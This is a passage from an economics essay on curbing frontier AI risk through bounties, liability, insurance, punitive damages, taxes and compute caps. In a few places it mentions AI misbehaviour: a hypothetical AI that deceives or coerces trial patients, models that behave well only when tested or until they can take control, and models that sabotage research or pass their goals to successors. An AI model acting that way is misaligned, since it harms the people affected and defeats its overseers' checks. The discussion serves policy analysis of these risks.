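These safeguards would help, but a large bounty still makes weak cases worth bringing. If the bounty is $10 million, a case with a 2% chance of success is worth $200,000 to the hunter before costs. If hunters accused 20,000 innocent people and the courts convicted 5% of them, there would be 1,000 wrongful convictions, which might well exceed the number of real offenders. Hanson also suggests that, with honest competition among hunters, courts might do without juries and accept weaker proof. That would be a serious mistake for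 an offence this hard to define.

A hunter might also accept a bribe from the offender to keep quiet. Extinction Bounties gives the example of a laboratory that faces a $50 million fine, of which the hunter would receive $10 million. If the laboratory instead pays the hunter $15 million, it saves $35 million and the hunter gets $5 million more than the bounty. Any payment between $10 million and $50 million leaves both of them better off.

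Hanson thinks deals to buy a bounty hunter's silence are harder to make than they look. Another hunter may find the same evidence, and the first may be bluffing, secretly recording the conversation, or planning to ask for more money later. When the fine is more than about three times the bounty, he would ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. The ban would also prevent a hunter who learned of a planned crime from selling the insurer a warning. A bounty equal to the fine would remove the reason for a deal, but it would also encourage hunters to spend far more on investigations.

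Collusion is a smaller problem for large AI projects than Extinction Bounties suggests. Any employee with proof could collect the $10 million bounty, so the laboratory has to offer each of them at least that much to stay quiet. It could bribe four people for a little over $40 million, but bribing six would cost more than the $50 million fine. A frontier developer has far more than six employees who know what it is training. Even a successful bribe acts as a penalty, since the laboratory in the example loses $15 million.

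The last objection, which is harder to answer, is that large fines and vague rules could frighten researchers away from useful work, including work on AI safety. Extinction Bounties admits this and calls it perhaps the biggest concern. The critic of the forum proposal added that people could use bounties deliberately to stop safety research. They would have fewer people to accuse, because safety researchers are a much smaller group than AI researchers as a whole. The proposer doubted that anyone would want to do this. But a bounty hunter who doesn't oppose safety research could still target a small safety charity if it is easier to sue than a company with a large legal team.

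The law could exempt safety research, but companies could then relabel their ordinary work as safety research, as with the tax credit. A compute limit would protect much safety research without an exemption, because a lot of it uses existing models. It would still stop any safety research that required training a new frontier model. Bounties look like a reasonable way to discover secret training runs above a clear limit, but a poor way to discourage "AI research" in general.

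### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

Bounty hunters can prove that a company carried out a forbidden training run before anyone is hurt. Liability usually comes later, when a victim sues. But a company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to work out for itself which research was too dangerous.

Liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. The possibility of a $100,000 lawsuit affects this person's decisions exactly as a $30,000 lawsuit would, because the other $70,000 can't be collected. Economists call such a person judgment-proof.

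In Shavell's model, a company can spend x on precautions, which reduce the chance of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm L, the best level of precaution for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L

A company with assets A, which are smaller than L, instead minimises

x + p(x) × A

An AI developer that doesn't have to pay for the whole loss its work causes spends too little on precautions. It may also do dangerous work that it would abandon if it had to pay in full.

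If a company worth $1 trillion starts a training run that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone in the United States, the expected harm is $34 billion, as before. But the company could pay only 0.03% of the $3.4 quadrillion loss, so its expected liability is $10 million. It would save money by not buying a $20 million safety measure that removed the risk.

Even $10 million is too high an estimate of what the law would add. If everyone died, the owners would lose their company whether or not they were liable, and there would be no court to order a payment and nobody to receive it. Liability for human extinction therefore gives the owners no extra financial reason to be cautious. Liability can matter a great deal for smaller disasters that courts and some victims survive.

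The liability rule also affects how much care a company takes. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell finds that judgment-proof companies often take more care under negligence, because proper care lets them escape liability.

Suppose the $1 trillion company has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and precautions costing $9.5 billion would cut the chance to 0.1%. Under strict liability the precautions reduce the company's expected payment from $10 billion to $1 billion, a saving of $9 billion, so they aren't worth buying. Under negligence they reduce it from $10 billion to nothing, so the company buys them.

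But the remaining 0.1% chance imposes $10 billion of expected harm on other people, and the careful company pays for none of it. A negligence rule can therefore make research safer without giving a company much reason to do less of it.

### Compulsory insurance

If a company can't pay for the harm it causes, the government could make it buy insurance from someone who can. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so the person will give up the activity unless it is worth at least that much.

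Insurance also changes how careful people are. If the insurer can see what precautions someone takes, cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500 in premiums. Without insurance, it would save them $100 in expected liability. But if the insurer can't see the precautions, it can't reward them with a lower premium, and insurance makes people less careful because the insurer pays after an accident. In Shavell's earlier model, people with compulsory full insurance take no care if insurers can't observe it.

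AI insurers could check some precautions, such as whether a company had hired outside testers or restricted access to its computers. It would be much harder to check whether a model behaves well only because it can tell that somebody is testing it. Shavell similarly argues that an insurer may easily see that a nuclear plant has safety equipment, but not how well the owner has trained its operators.

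Compulsory insurance could work for large disasters that stop well short of extinction. Suppose the $50 billion company has a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of damage. Without insurance, lawsuits would cost it $500 million on average, leaving most of its $2 billion profit. Full cover would cost at least $3 billion, so the company would cancel the run. The premium would act as a corrective tax, set by insurers with their own money at stake.

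Insurance can't work for extinction. No insurer has $3.4 quadrillion, so insurers couldn't pay the damages either. They would also know that nobody could make a claim after everyone had died, so competition would push the price of such a policy towards zero.

Supporters of "apocalypse insurance" try to solve this by requiring AI companies to pay everyone whose life they would put at risk before they are allowed to take that risk. The supporter who set out the idea argued that risking people's lives without paying them resembles theft, so even a libertarian who dislikes regulation should want AI companies to pay or stop. That supporter wasn't offering a complete policy and doubted that the world could organise one.

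One reader estimated the bill at about $100 billion a year, based on a forecast of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, a value for the world of 20 times its annual output, and payments spread over 77 years. On the same assumptions, anyone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year.

Other readers pointed out that people would demand very different prices, and some would refuse any amount. One said that $1 million would be enough to accept a 16% chance of death now, but that someone who already had $50 million would turn down any offer. If everyone has to agree, a single refusal stops the research. If an official sets the price instead, the payment is a corrective tax whose proceeds go to the public. This avoids having to collect money after extinction, but officials still have to decide how likely extinction is.

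A company could also avoid paying by offering people a share of the wealth its future AI will create, which costs it nothing today. If it promised the public 91% of that wealth instead of 90%, it could claim to have paid a fortune without changing anything it does. The payments would have to be in cash to have much effect on research.

### Damages for near misses

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm related to a catastrophic risk, the company should pay for both the harm and the risk. Courts would charge for the risk before a catastrophe, while they still can, by awarding punitive damages, which are money beyond what the victim lost.

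In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will mistreat people to reach its goal, but the harm falls far short of human extinction. If training and deploying the system created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the punitive damages across all such cases should total one millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy.

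Weil divides the total among the victims with a formula:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one victim, and N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss that courts can compensate. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average EP across all the injuries. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

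With a one-in-a-million risk, and counting only American lives, N is $3.4 billion. Suppose one patient lost $1 million out of total losses of $100 million, and the injury was of average relevance. The patient would receive 1% of $3.4 billion, or $34 million, in addition to the original $1 million. If the injury was half as relevant as the average, the punitive award would be $17 million.

This is a clever way to collect before a catastrophe, but it works only if a smaller accident happens first. Suppose the chance of such an accident is one in ten. For the company to pay $3.4 billion on average, it must owe $34 billion when an accident occurs. The formula produces that award if CT is the average loss predicted beforehand, including the nine cases in ten with no accident. Weil defines CT that way but then suggests that courts could estimate the harm the system actually did. In that case, the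 total award would be only $3.4 billion, and the company's average payment would fall to $340 million.

The larger award brings back the problem Shavell identified. The table shows the highest risk of killing all Americans for which a company could pay the full punitive damages, assuming it had no insurance and owed nothing else.

| Company's value | If a smaller accident is certain to come first | If there is a one-in-ten chance of one |
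|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 680,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 34,000 |

Many people who want to slow AI down think the risk is far higher than any of these. On their estimates, punitive damages would bankrupt the company before it had paid in full. The threat of bankruptcy might still be a strong deterrent, since no board wants to lose the whole company after a minor accident, but the payment would fall short of the expected harm.

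The rule also works badly if the most dangerous AI systems cause no smaller harms first. The developer of an AI that behaved perfectly until it could take control would never pay damages. Weil acknowledges that a company could escape punitive damages by preventing every smaller harm that a court could compensate. Normally this would be a good result, but a company might achieve it by teaching a model not to get caught.

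Juries would still need an estimate of N. Weil suggests that experts test whether a model is capable of causing each kind of catastrophe, and how likely it is to do so if it can. Adding these up gives a minimum estimate, because there may be dangers that nobody thought of. The court would ask what a reasonable person would have believed when the company trained or deployed the model, given what the company knew or should have known. A company therefore couldn't protect itself by refusing to look for problems. But experts who disagree about the danger before a training run will probably still disagree in front of a jury.

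Hanson has proposed liability rules for the danger that an AI becomes powerful very quickly, which people in the field call "foom". *Foom Liability* (2023) initially interprets this as nearly a total ban on AI with general human-level abilities. Liability can amount to a ban when a company must show that it could pay an enormous award and no insurer will cover the company. Insurers, rather than elected officials, would then in effect decide whether the research could go ahead.

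### Making rivals share the bill

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if a frontier AI developer caused a disaster and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, based on a formula that estimated each company's risk from measures such as compute and AI revenue. Friedman takes the idea from the American funds that insurers pay into when one of them fails.

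He hopes that developers would then watch each other and share safety methods, since a rival's mistake could cost them money. They might also form a joint insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients. Developers understand the technology better than regulators do, and could change their precautions faster than a legislature could change the law.

This would substantially increase the compensation available after some disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Five developers worth $1 trillion each could together pay about 31% of that, compared with about 6% for one alone. If the loss were $3.4 quadrillion, the five could pay about 0.15%.

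The rule would not directly make the company that caused the disaster more careful, because the most it could lose would still be everything it owned. Any improvement would have to come from pressure by its rivals, who might not know what happens inside its laboratories. Also, if the suggested formula bases each share only on compute and revenue, a developer that makes its models safer would still pay the same share of the cost of a rival's disaster. It could pay less by using less compute, so the rule might reduce research a little, but it would not reward doing the same amount of research more safely. A better formula would also include the results of outside safety tests.

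### What existing fines punish

Governments already fine AI companies for failing to meet specific duties. Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do this if a provider breaks the Act's rules, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores an order to fix a problem. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the serious risks they create, so the fines are partly tied to risk. However, a provider that meets its duties pays no fine, regardless of how much capability research it does.

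California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. For the company that expects a $2 billion profit from its training run, one penalty is at most 0.05% of that, small enough to treat as a price. The company can also go ahead with the run without any penalty, as long as it publishes and follows its own framework and reports serious incidents.

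## The case that AI research should not be taxed

Research also helps people who do not pay for it, and a corrective tax has to take account of this. If B is what a training run is worth to everyone outside the company, the run is worthwhile when

G + B > C + p × L

The company compares only G with C. The charge that would lead it to the right decision is therefore

p × L − B

The economists' strongest argument against a tax is that if B is larger than p × L, the charge is negative, and the government should pay the company to do more research.

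Suppose a training run that earns its company $3 billion is worth $9 billion to everyone else. If it adds a 1 in 1 million chance of killing all Americans, the expected harm is $3.4 billion and the company should receive a subsidy of $5.6 billion. If it adds a 1 in 100,000 chance, the expected harm is $34 billion and the company should pay a tax of $25 billion. The subsidy becomes a tax at a risk of about 1 in 380,000, or about 1 in 9 million if officials count everyone in the world.

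### How economists estimate the benefits to others

Research benefits people other than those who do it. Customers often pay less for a new product than it is worth to them, competitors copy it, and later inventors build on it. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2022) estimate the total benefit to society by imagining that the United States stops all research for a year and then resumes the same projects. The country saves a year's research spending, about 2.7% of GDP. But every later advance arrives a year late, which leaves the country about 1.8% poorer in each future year. With future income discounted at 5% a year, those losses add up to 36% of a year's GDP, or 13 times the saving.

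This calculation attributes all productivity growth to formal research, which overstates its contribution. Jones and Summers try several corrections that lower the estimate, and others that raise it because GDP leaves out most health gains. They still find large returns.

Economists study individual companies to separate the benefits of research from the damage it does to competitors. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) uses data on listed American companies from 1980 to 2015 and a method from *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013). Under this method, two companies are close in technology if they patent the same kinds of invention, and close in the market if they sell in the same industries. A camera maker and a manufacturer of medical scanners might share technology without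 sharing customers. If the scanner company becomes more productive when companies like the camera maker do more research, knowledge has probably spread between them. If a company's research lowers the value of others that sell the same products, it has probably taken customers from them.

Two companies might also do well at the same time because demand for their technology has risen. To account for this, Lucking and colleagues use differences in federal and state tax credits, which change what research costs a company for reasons largely unrelated to demand. The estimated effect of other companies' research on a company's productivity remains after this check, but the effect on its stock-market value falls by about two-thirds.

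They find that when technologically similar companies increase their stock of research by 10%, a company's output rises by about 2.3%. A 10% increase in its own research raises its output by only 0.15%. They turn these effects into annual returns by multiplying by 2.345, the typical ratio of a company's sales to its stock of research:

Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6%

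The 0.231 is the gain to other companies. The 0.043 represents sales the company takes from its rivals, which benefit its owners but not society. An extra dollar of research therefore adds about 58 cents a year to the country's output, of which the company would count only 14 cents as its own gain. The formulas assume all companies are the same size and have the same links with one another, so the four-to-one ratio is a rough guide.

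### Why the average does not settle the question for frontier AI

These returns measure output and leave out the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened. A company whose research had a 1% chance of killing everyone would have the same measured return as a harmless one for as long as everyone survived. The calculation based on GDP also leaves out this risk.

The benefits of frontier AI may also be much larger than average, because a capable general model has uses in almost every industry. Bloom and colleagues find that smaller companies produce lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches, which is hardly true of frontier developers. Studies of this kind also largely miss benefits that appear decades later in distant industries, as many of electricity's did.

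But frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, so much of what one gains may come at another's expense. In the original study, the rivalry effects were largest in pharmaceuticals, arguably because companies develop "me-too" drugs that resemble existing ones. Lucking and colleagues warn that if these effects outweigh the spread of knowledge, companies may do too much research in an "arms race". They also find that companies do more research when their competitors do, and that this tendency has grown since the mid-1990s.

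A government setting a tax needs to know what the next training run would add. The thirteen-to-one figure is an average over all research, including the most valuable discoveries, so it is a poor guide to what the fifth company adds by training much the same model. Lucking and colleagues do estimate the return on an extra dollar, but for a typical company in their sample.

The spread of knowledge can be harmful. If one developer's discovery lets four others build more capable models cheaply, economists would normally count this as a benefit to the four. But if the models are dangerous, there are now five of them instead of one. A high social return is a good reason to subsidise most research, but a government can't use it to decide whether to tax or subsidise the next frontier training run.

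### Objections to a compute tax

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) starts from a standard result in tax theory, the Diamond–Mirrlees result. It holds that governments should tax what people finally consume rather than the goods businesses use to make other goods, because taxing those goods makes production less efficient. Compute goes into products from medical scans to weather forecasts, so a tax on it raises the cost of them all. Brookings' *Future tax policy* compares this to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

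The Chamley–Judd result is that governments should not tax capital, at least in the long run. Data centres are capital, and Albrecht argues that taxing them would discourage investment and lower wages, because workers would have fewer tools. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dispute this for a future in which advanced robots no longer need workers. Albrecht thinks the result holds until robots have completely replaced workers.

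He then asks whether governments should subsidise compute. One reason to do so is learning by doing: a manufacturer that has made a million chips can make the next million more cheaply, and future buyers benefit without paying for what it learned. Another is that compute may be a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, which improves over time and leads to inventions in many other industries. A chip company doesn't collect the full value of a drug discovered using its chips, so it may produce too few chips.

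Albrecht titles this part of his essay "The optimal rate is below zero", but he argues for a weaker claim. He admits that most of the learning may stay inside Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in which case it isn't an externality. He also distrusts arguments from externalities, because people can use them to assert that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone. He concludes only that it isn't obvious that the corrective tax should be positive. This is reasonable, but it doesn't support a zero tax any more than a positive one.

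The two results from tax theory don't rule out a corrective tax either. They are about how to raise money efficiently when production does no uncorrected harm to outsiders. If smoke from steel mills is killing the neighbours, a tax on smoke makes steel more expensive but can still leave the country better off. The steel comparison therefore supports taxing the smoke rather than the steel. Gordon and Patel object that a compute tax discourages the training that makes models better, but someone who fears more capable models would want to discourage that training.

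Other economists criticised the compute tax in a *Wall Street Journal* report in May 2026. According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), Pascual Restrepo of Yale pointed out that AI already helps with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and that more expensive compute would slow this work. He also feared that heavy taxes would push AI development overseas. The Taiwanese news site udn's *課徵算力稅 美國主流議題* also reports his remark that most economists consider the tax unnecessary or too crude. The objection that the tax is too crude is a good one, but it is also a reason to consider a narrower tax.

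Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford objected that a compute tax addresses the wrong problem. A company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines, partly because of payroll taxes, and he would correct that imbalance first. Restrepo's own research supports this. MIT Sloan's *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'* describes a brief in which he and his colleagues put the average American tax rate at 25% for labour and, in recent decades, 5% for capital such as equipment and software. Cutting payroll taxes would narrow the gap without making compute more expensive, whereas raising taxes on equipment would have some of the same effects as a compute tax.

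Equal taxes on workers and machines might well protect jobs, but a developer would still ignore the trillions that a disaster could cost other people.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

A much richer and healthier world might justify some risk of extinction. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much. In his simplest model, which uses illustrative numbers, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

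Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that people gain from growth, so society should keep using AI. As people get richer, they value a year of life at a larger multiple of their consumption. Society should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

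With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, society should stop using the AI when the multiple, now six, reaches ten. If the annual risk is 2%, the stopping point is five, which the multiple has already passed, so society should not use the AI at all.

The time it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often assume "log utility", under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. In that case, society should use AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times its starting level, running a one-in-three risk of extinction over that period.

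Jones also considers people for whom extra consumption loses value faster, keeping growth and yearly risk the same as before. On a scale where life today scores 6, doubling their consumption raises the score to 6.5, and even infinite consumption can't raise it above 7. They should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total extinction risk of 4%.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. In this model, AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking. Jones uses γ (gamma) for how quickly extra consumption loses value; log utility is a γ of 1.

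| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than wealth. People soon have most of what money can give them, but an extra year of life remains valuable. Avoiding an early death from cancer is also the same kind of gain as avoiding one from AI, so one can directly offset the other. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree. Those who do should accept less risk than the table suggests.

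The table compares adopting AI with never adopting it, but a tax may only delay it. Jones says he leaves out delay and spending on safety. On his assumptions about longer lives, each year of waiting raises people's chance of dying by half a percentage point and reduces their consumption somewhat. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, well below the 29% limit, and waiting five years would reduce this to 5%. The delay would add about 2.5 percentage points to people's chance of dying but cut the extinction risk by 5, so it would probably be worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if waiting reduced the risk only to 9%. An extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, considers pauses, and according to a correction in August 2025, some pause is best in certain cases.

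Opponents of a tax have a much better argument in the lives lost to delay than in the average return on research. Halving the American death rate would save about 1.7 million lives a year. At $10 million per life, a training run that brought this forward by one month would be worth $1.4 trillion to Americans, so it would deserve a subsidy unless it added more than a 1 in 2,400 chance of killing all Americans.

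That is a lot to expect of one training run. The $10 million figure is also too high for many of the people saved, because they would be old. If a rival would have reached the same result a week later, the run brings the benefit forward by only a week.

### Taxing only the dangerous work

Supporters of a tax can reply that the benefits and the dangers may come from different activities. Suppose one company trains a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. It earns $1 billion, provides another $4 billion in benefits to outsiders and adds no risk of catastrophe. A second company trains a more capable general model, which earns $10 billion, provides $4 billion in benefits to outsiders and causes $34 billion in expected harm. A flat charge of $2 billion on each training run would stop the protein model but not the dangerous one. A charge of $30 billion on the dangerous run alone would stop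 it without affecting the protein model.

A charge could also apply only to training new frontier models, so a bank that uses an existing model to detect fraud would pay nothing. This answers much of Restrepo's objection, provided officials can tell which training runs are dangerous.

A tax can't target only the danger from AI research if the same abilities produce both the benefits and the danger. Jones thinks AI is most likely to threaten human survival in the same circumstances in which it could greatly raise living standards. For example, a model that could work out how to cure most cancers might also be able to design a dangerous virus. Any tax or penalty on that model would delay the cures, so the government would have to weigh them against the risk.

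To reject even a narrow charge on these grounds, a critic has to show that the runs it covers benefit outsiders at least as much as they are expected to harm them. Only the benefits of doing the runs now count, because a run delayed until next year can still produce most of its benefits. On the most hopeful assumption above, that AI will halve the death rate, a run that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all Americans breaks even if it brings the halving forward by about 18 hours. At a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would have to bring the halving forward by 73 days, and at 1 in 100, by two years.

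These figures include only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, while a delay would not, so anyone who cares about those generations should require a larger benefit to justify the risk of extinction. Albrecht, Restrepo and Brynjolfsson don't make this comparison, because the compute tax they were criticising was mainly a response to lost jobs.

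## The case for fixed limits instead of prices

Some people who want less AI research prefer fixed limits to a tax, because a government that sets a tax can't be sure how much research companies will still do. Companies will pay the tax and carry on if a training run is worth more to them than officials guessed. To control the amount directly, a government could cap the total, pause the work altogether, or require a licence for each large run.

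*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the licensing approach. Its rules would depend on how much compute a company uses and could include risk assessments, approval in advance, reports on data-centre use and checks before release. Countries without a certified system of this kind would not be allowed to import advanced chips.

### When a cap does better than a tax

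The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with fixed limits in his 1974 paper "Prices vs. Quantities". If the government knew exactly what research was worth to companies, it could get the same result either way. If it doesn't know, it can fix the price of research with a tax or the amount with a cap, but the other will be uncertain.

Applied to AI research, Weitzman's formula is

Δ = σ² × (c − d) ÷ (2 × c²)

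Δ is how much better off society is, on average, with the best tax than with the best cap. The variance σ² measures how unsure the government is about the value of research to companies. c is how quickly the value to companies of a little more research falls as they do more of it, and d is how quickly the harm from a little more rises. A tax is better if c is larger than d, and a cap is better if d is larger.

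Suppose companies use ten units of training compute a year. At that level, slightly more compute is worth $4 billion per unit to them and causes everyone else $4 billion per unit of expected harm. With each further unit, the value per unit falls by $100 million and the harm per unit rises by $400 million. Ten units is the right amount, and the government can aim for it with a tax of $4 billion per unit or a cap of ten units.

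Now suppose the government has misjudged the value of compute to companies by $500 million per unit, and is as likely to have guessed too low as too high. If it guessed too low, companies facing the tax use 15 units. The extra five do an average of $5 billion of harm each, or $25 billion, but are worth only $21.25 billion to the companies. If it guessed too high, they use only five units, which avoids $15 billion of harm but gives up $18.75 billion of value. Either way, the tax leaves society $3.75 billion worse off than the cap. The formula gives the same answer, in billions:

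Δ = 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.4) ÷ (2 × 0.01) = −3.75

If every unit did the same $4 billion of harm, d would be zero and the tax would do better than the cap by $1.25 billion.

People who favour a cap think AI research is more like the steep case. A little more research might take AI past a threshold, such as the ability to improve itself without human help, beyond which the danger rises very fast. The value of research to frontier developers may also fall slowly as they do more of it, which would make c small. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that when c is small, a small error in the tax causes a large error in the amount of research.

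But a threshold favours a cap only if officials have some idea where it is. Suppose crossing it would do $80 billion of harm, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the first 20 units. Each of those units then adds the same $4 billion of expected harm, so the tax is better again. This weakens the argument for a cap on the grounds that nobody knows where the danger begins.

The formula has been more useful in industries that officials understand better. In *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) applied it to fish that swim in schools, assuming no search costs. They found that taxes are likely to be better than tradable quotas if the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve. They also warn that the analysis may fail if the cost of catching more fish depends on how many are left. AI research has a similar complication, since each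 advance can make the next one cheaper.

### Four ways to slow frontier developers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter about slowing automated AI development. The group, which forecasts AI progress, spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals and calls them tentative. It suggests four options:

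1. **A pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. **Compute floors.** Companies must spend at least 70% of their compute, for example, on customers and 25% on safety research. That leaves 5% for capability research.
3. **A lag.** Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
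4. **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government requires it to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

The group would start with the simplest option and work towards the risk ceiling, using either the floors or the lag along the way. It mentions taxes as another way to influence companies, but none of its four options relies on them.

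Companies could relabel capability research as safety research to meet the compute floors, just as they could to claim tax credits. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would be paying for work that it then had to share with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant. The group would therefore begin with a floor of about 5% and raise it if the rules worked.

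The lag would delay the point at which an AI model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. It would have the most effect if AI were greatly speeding up research and very little if it weren't, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have less reason to oppose the lag.

The group likes the risk ceiling best because it limits the danger itself. A company could meet the ceiling by using safer but less efficient methods, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved, without necessarily slowing down. But assessors would have to estimate the danger while companies pressed them for a low figure. A government could also pressure assessors to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a 70% floor that applied to everyone.

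A ceiling of 1% a month is very loose. The Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of catastrophic failure to 1 in 1 billion per flight hour. Three AI companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe between them. That is close to the result in the group's own example, in which assessors put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if AI development continues at full speed and around 40% under the ceiling.

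The corrective tax would be much stricter than the ceiling. If a takeover killed everyone in the United States, a company running a 1% risk would owe $34 trillion a month at the usual value of life, and would have to stop. The ceiling allows the work because the group suggests basing it on what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China, rather than on the size of the harm.

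### How much safety a delay could buy

Extra time makes AI safer only if companies learn something useful in that time, and nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a working paper by Gan (2026), builds an economic model around this unknown. Its main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, which Gan says are not estimates.

In the model, a developer divides a growing supply of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost all intellectual work. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The danger at any moment is

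(danger of running the current model + danger of each advance × speed) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the danger halves each time S rises by about 0.69. If S doesn't grow, slowing down can increase the danger, because the developer makes the same advances but runs each dangerous model for longer. If safety research achieved nothing, compute floors that delayed AI by a year would raise the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points.

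Gan asks whether a government can promise both a ceiling on the monthly danger and a delay of no more than a year, roughly the time a rival country would need to catch up. In his example, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the danger of running the final model would be 57 times the three companies' combined ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If they used all the compute, each halving would take about three months, and the whole reduction would take 17 months.

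The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would be too short, and no rule could guarantee both sufficient safety research and a delay of no more than 12 months.

Under one plan, the developer spends a year only on safety research, then develops AI at the original pace. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can do the original capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half and spend the rest on safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for full-speed development at the assumed productivity.

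However, customers would receive nothing for 30 months, and over five years they would lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services. The developer would have no sales during those 30 months, so somebody else would have to pay for its chips. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a version with seven and a half months of initial safety research would also leave an 8% risk, but customers would lose about 4% of the five-year value.

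The ceiling alone does not reduce the risk from 75% to 8%. If the developer simply slows down whenever it reaches the ceiling and moves the spare compute to safety research, the risk is still about 65%. Companies that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Gan compares his rules to Weitzman's. A ceiling sets the level of danger but leaves the length of the delay uncertain, while pauses and compute floors do the opposite. The table shows the risk of catastrophe under the AI Futures Project's options, each adjusted to delay AI by a year. The risk under full-speed development is 75% in every column.

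| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | Half as productive | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 40% | 54% |
| Pause, with all compute used for customers | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Lag on models used for research | 68% | 81% | 87% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 96% | Over 99% |

The ceiling does worst in this version of Gan's model because it slows development late, when companies are already running very dangerous models. The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown, arguing that more capable AI can help with safety research and so makes each extra month more valuable. Gan's model can also support that view. If safety research becomes more productive as compute grows, the ceiling reduces the risk to about 1%, lower than any other rule in the comparison. Nobody has measured whether safety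 research does become more productive in this way.

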